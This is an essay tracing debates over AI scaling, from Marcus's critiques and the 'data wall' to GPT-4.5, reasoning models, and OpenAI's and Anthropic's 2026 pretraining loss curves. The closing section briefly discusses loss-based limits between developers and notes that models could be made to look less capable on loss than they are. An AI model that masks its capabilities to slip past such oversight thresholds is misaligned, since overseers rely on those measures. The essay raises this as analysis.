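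Part of Marcus's evidence came from DeepMind, whose largest language model at the time was Gopher. Less than three weeks later, Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, showed that Gopher had trained on far too little text for its size. Some of the weak returns Marcus noticed therefore came from splitting compute badly between parameters and data. A year after the essay, OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

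Marcus's complaint about truthfulness held up better, since GPT-4 still invented facts. He has also argued that he was partly right because later models often solve problems by writing and running code, which is a symbolic method. That may be fair, but the neural networks kept improving too.

### Two warnings about data

In December 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Will scaling work?*, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic relied on an extrapolation that a model would need about 10^35 FLOP of training to write a convincing scientific paper, and concluded that developers had about 100,000 times too little text. A training run of that size, at 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 580,000 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 times Epoch AI's later central estimate of the usable stock of text.

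Patel himself leaned towards the believer. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to human-level AI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right.

The sceptic's extrapolation assumed that a model would learn to write papers only by getting better at predicting text, but reinforcement learning (RL) turned out to be a much more efficient way. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a pretraining loss of about 0.76. If the model trained on roughly 10^27 FLOP, it needed a hundred-millionth of the compute that the sceptic had estimated.

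The sceptic had also pointed to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Claude 2 had solved 4.8% of the tasks and GPT-4 1.7%. Within two years, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened to remove unfair tasks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated the data wall as a serious uncertainty in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He noted that Llama 3 had trained on over 15 trillion tokens, while simple deduplication left only about 30 trillion in Common Crawl, so more scraping would soon stop helping. He expected developers to get around the problem with synthetic data and RL, and compared existing pretraining to skimming a mathematics textbook once without doing the exercises.

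Epoch AI estimated that more text remained than he had counted, but he correctly predicted what developers would try next. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, three months later.

### Orion and "peak data"

In November 2024 *The Information* reported that Orion, OpenAI's next flagship model, had matched GPT-4 after about 20% of its training. But employees who had tried Orion said that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some doubted that it was reliably better at coding. *The Information* attributed the smaller improvement partly to a shortage of good text. Reuters then reported that Ilya Sutskever thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic were also falling short of expectations.

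Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both ran companies that needed investors to believe scaling would continue. Altman replied on X, "there is no wall". Amodei said on Lex Fridman's podcast that month that scaling would probably continue, though nobody could be sure, and that running out of data was one possible obstacle. He said people had raised objections at every stage, and each time researchers had found a way around the problem or scaling itself had solved it.

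Sutskever went further in a December talk at the NeurIPS conference. He said that the world had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet, and that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He compared text to a fossil fuel and named agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning at inference as possible successors to pretraining.

The evidence supports Sutskever's "peak data" claim if he meant only that the supply of text grows much more slowly than compute. Published dataset sizes contradict the claim if he meant that developers had already used all the good text, since even the largest known dataset, Qwen3's, is well below the estimated stock of good human text.

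In November 2025 he clarified his position, writing that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing. Better test scores can't settle this version of his claim, because he doubts that models generalise the way people do.

### How people received GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and published these scores, among others, at launch. The last column gives the scores of a small reasoning model at its highest reasoning setting.

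| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table, but developers paid 15 to 30 times as much per token for it. The much cheaper o3-mini was better at science, mathematics and code. Altman had warned that GPT-4.5 was expensive and wouldn't top the benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked his followers on X to compare answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 without knowing which was which, and they preferred GPT-4's on four of five questions. Marcus called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger". In April, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw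 the model from its developer service.

The reports about Orion were therefore largely accurate, but it is less clear that they showed scaling had hit a wall. Karpathy estimated that Orion used about 10 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, 10 times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, and 70 times cuts it by about half, so it was unrealistic to expect another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

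The GPT-4.5 team judged its work more by loss than by benchmarks, according to a summary of a discussion with the team by the software company Weights & Biases. GPT-4.5 did well by that measure. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, a flagship released in 2026. In early 2025, OpenAI had a base model about as good as GPT-5.5's, but it was too expensive for most uses.

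In the same discussion, the team also said that OpenAI was becoming limited more by data than by compute, and that learning more from the same data would be the next big research problem. GPT-4.5 is therefore reasonable evidence that costs were rising and that data was becoming something of a constraint, but poor evidence that pretraining had stopped working.

### The turn to reasoning models

OpenAI announced o3 a week after Sutskever's talk and reported that the model scored 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI later measured only about 10% for the version OpenAI released. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open reasoning model, and described how it was trained. Other developers soon had similar models.

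This explains how OpenAI's models kept improving while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Lorica gives a 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which appears to be measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale for many benchmarks. That is slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI, even though GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss.

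Progress on coding and mathematics sped up around the time newspapers were reporting a slowdown. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the later models. On three of its four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the time horizons of recent models, compared with METR's old estimate of 7 months.

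Reports in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall thus described one method at a few companies. They were poor predictors of what the same companies would achieve a year later, partly because o1 was already public and few people knew how much RL would improve models.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of pretraining loss that lets readers check some of this history. The table converts the loss values listed by overfeed.news into perplexity and the probability that a model typically gave the correct next token (the geometric mean).

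| Point on the scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

Cotra and Denain date the change of slope to February 2026, when the rate of decline went from 0.022 a year to 0.156 a year. At the faster pace, a developer would get from 0.76 to the value in the last row in about five to six months, compared with roughly three to four years at the slower pace.

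The sevenfold difference between the slopes is approximate. METR's range is fourfold to tenfold, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A straight line also fits the early period poorly. The line falls by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, but the measured loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, and most later models stayed near GPT-4's level until GPT-5.3. The fast period covers less than a year and only a few models, and Cotra and Denain left out an even better internal model that OpenAI had included in its chart.

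A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was. GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer than GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as before would have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide about two years of improvement at the slower pace. But OpenAI made this switch in 2024, so it can't explain a drop that started in 2026.

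### Why loss fell faster in 2026

If compute grows at a steady rate and methods stay the same, the Chinchilla formula predicts that each year's fall in loss will be smaller than the last. Something other than the amount of compute must also have changed.

One explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. When it solved the problems, it could apply all the delayed research at once and use computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. The next big pretraining run seems to have followed five or six months later, which is long enough, since outsiders think such a run takes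 three or four months. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but thinks it should be the default until someone offers a better one.

More compute could explain a drop of this size. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the model with a loss of 0.76 took about 10^27, compute rose 50-fold. How much this should lower the loss depends on E, the part of the loss on OpenAI's code that no model could remove, and nobody outside the company knows its value. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla exponents to show how much more compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76.

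| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 41 times |

If the irreducible loss is at most about 0.6, larger runs alone could therefore account for all of the improvement since GPT-4, and better methods should have improved results further. On these figures, the long flat stretch is harder to explain than the drop, which fits gw's account. However, the calculation is only a plausibility check, because the exponents come from smaller models and ordinary web text.

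Better data is another candidate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that data had contributed more than model design to efficiency at small scale. They avoided comparing models by their loss on one fixed text, because the models had trained on different datasets and a model tends to predict text better when it has trained on similar text. OpenAI's chart has this problem, since its fixed text is code and developers have recently concentrated on code. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from choosing how much code to include.

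Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests that this matters less than one might fear. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others. Replacing code with web text hardly changed the main result, which concerns the link between loss and capability.

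But OpenAI's own code might be unusually easy for later GPT models to predict if the test set includes recent code that GPT models helped to write. Measuring the same 13 models on several kinds of new human-written text would show whether that had happened.

AI may also have sped up the research. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the estimated doubling in the pace of progress to help from AI. METR also tested the effect of better models directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave researchers eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot covered a single task with a clear measure of success, so it can't show how much AI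 speeds up research as a whole.

In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) notes from OpenAI's report on its own research that researchers' use of AI tokens rose by about 900% after July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher barely increased. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, because OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's and should help its researchers almost as much. The argument isn't decisive, because the experiments could have become better or larger without becoming more numerous. The timing is more relevant here, since most of the growth in AI use came after February, too late to have started the drop in loss.

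Pachocki thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This forecast would be odd if AI had already caused most of the 2026 improvement. Delayed research and larger runs seem to be the best-supported explanation for that improvement so far, and better data probably contributed.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss also falls over time in the curve Kaplan published on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 too, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

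The two companies measured loss on different text, so the shapes of their curves are comparable but the values aren't. If a shortage of text or a basic limit of pretraining had caused OpenAI's flat stretch, Anthropic should have hit it at about the same time. Anthropic's steadier curve suggests that much of OpenAI's trouble was specific to OpenAI. However, Anthropic started from a different position, and a company with smaller training runs might hit the same limit later.

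### Did capabilities speed up too?

The sharp break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear at the corresponding time in two broader measures of capability, ECI and METR's own MCI. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich made the comparison in a METR research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarises.

To explain this, they propose that a model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts text and on how effectively the finished model uses extra output tokens, for example to reason or correct mistakes. ECI and MCI let models use tokens flexibly, so better token use can raise scores even when loss stays flat. OpenAI may have relied mostly on improving token use in 2024 and 2025 and more on pretraining in 2026, which would have left the overall pace about the same.

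Researchers could test this by limiting every model to short answers. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should follow pretraining loss more closely and show a clearer break in 2026. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

Ivanov's results from open models fit the idea that both abilities matter. At a fixed pretraining loss, newer reasoning models gained 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress could have continued with no improvement in pretraining loss. The sample covers only 18 months, and Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

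The dispute over Anthropic is about an index, called AECI in the discussion, that METR used in its November assessment. The index rose about 29 points a year in the fast period. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the points and finds that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone can't explain the data. But if part of the improvement came from a single new class of model, extending the steep line would overstate the pace of future progress.

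The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. If so, a company that improved mainly at coding would appear to speed up more on Anthropic's index.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 came from large-scale RL arriving later there than at OpenAI, and that AI-assisted research may have had little to do with it. On ECI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, rather than the whole industry speeding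 up twice and reaching four times its original pace.

METR saw internal evidence that outsiders can't check, so nostalgebraist's argument doesn't refute its assessment. Neither side argues that progress has stalled. If the cause is a one-time change in training, progress should settle at a new steady pace, but if AI is helping to build better AI, the pace could keep rising. Another year or two of models would help to tell the two explanations apart.

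### Pauses that developers choose

A future gap in these curves could come from a deliberate delay rather than a limit on scaling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, loss falls by about 0.018 in six weeks, almost as much as it fell in a full year at the earlier pace. Someone who saw only the published losses might therefore mistake such a delay for the start of a plateau.

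Agreements between developers could produce longer flat stretches. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Developers would then have a reason to put more effort into RL, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. They might also find ways to make a model's loss suggest it is less capable than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text however capable it was.
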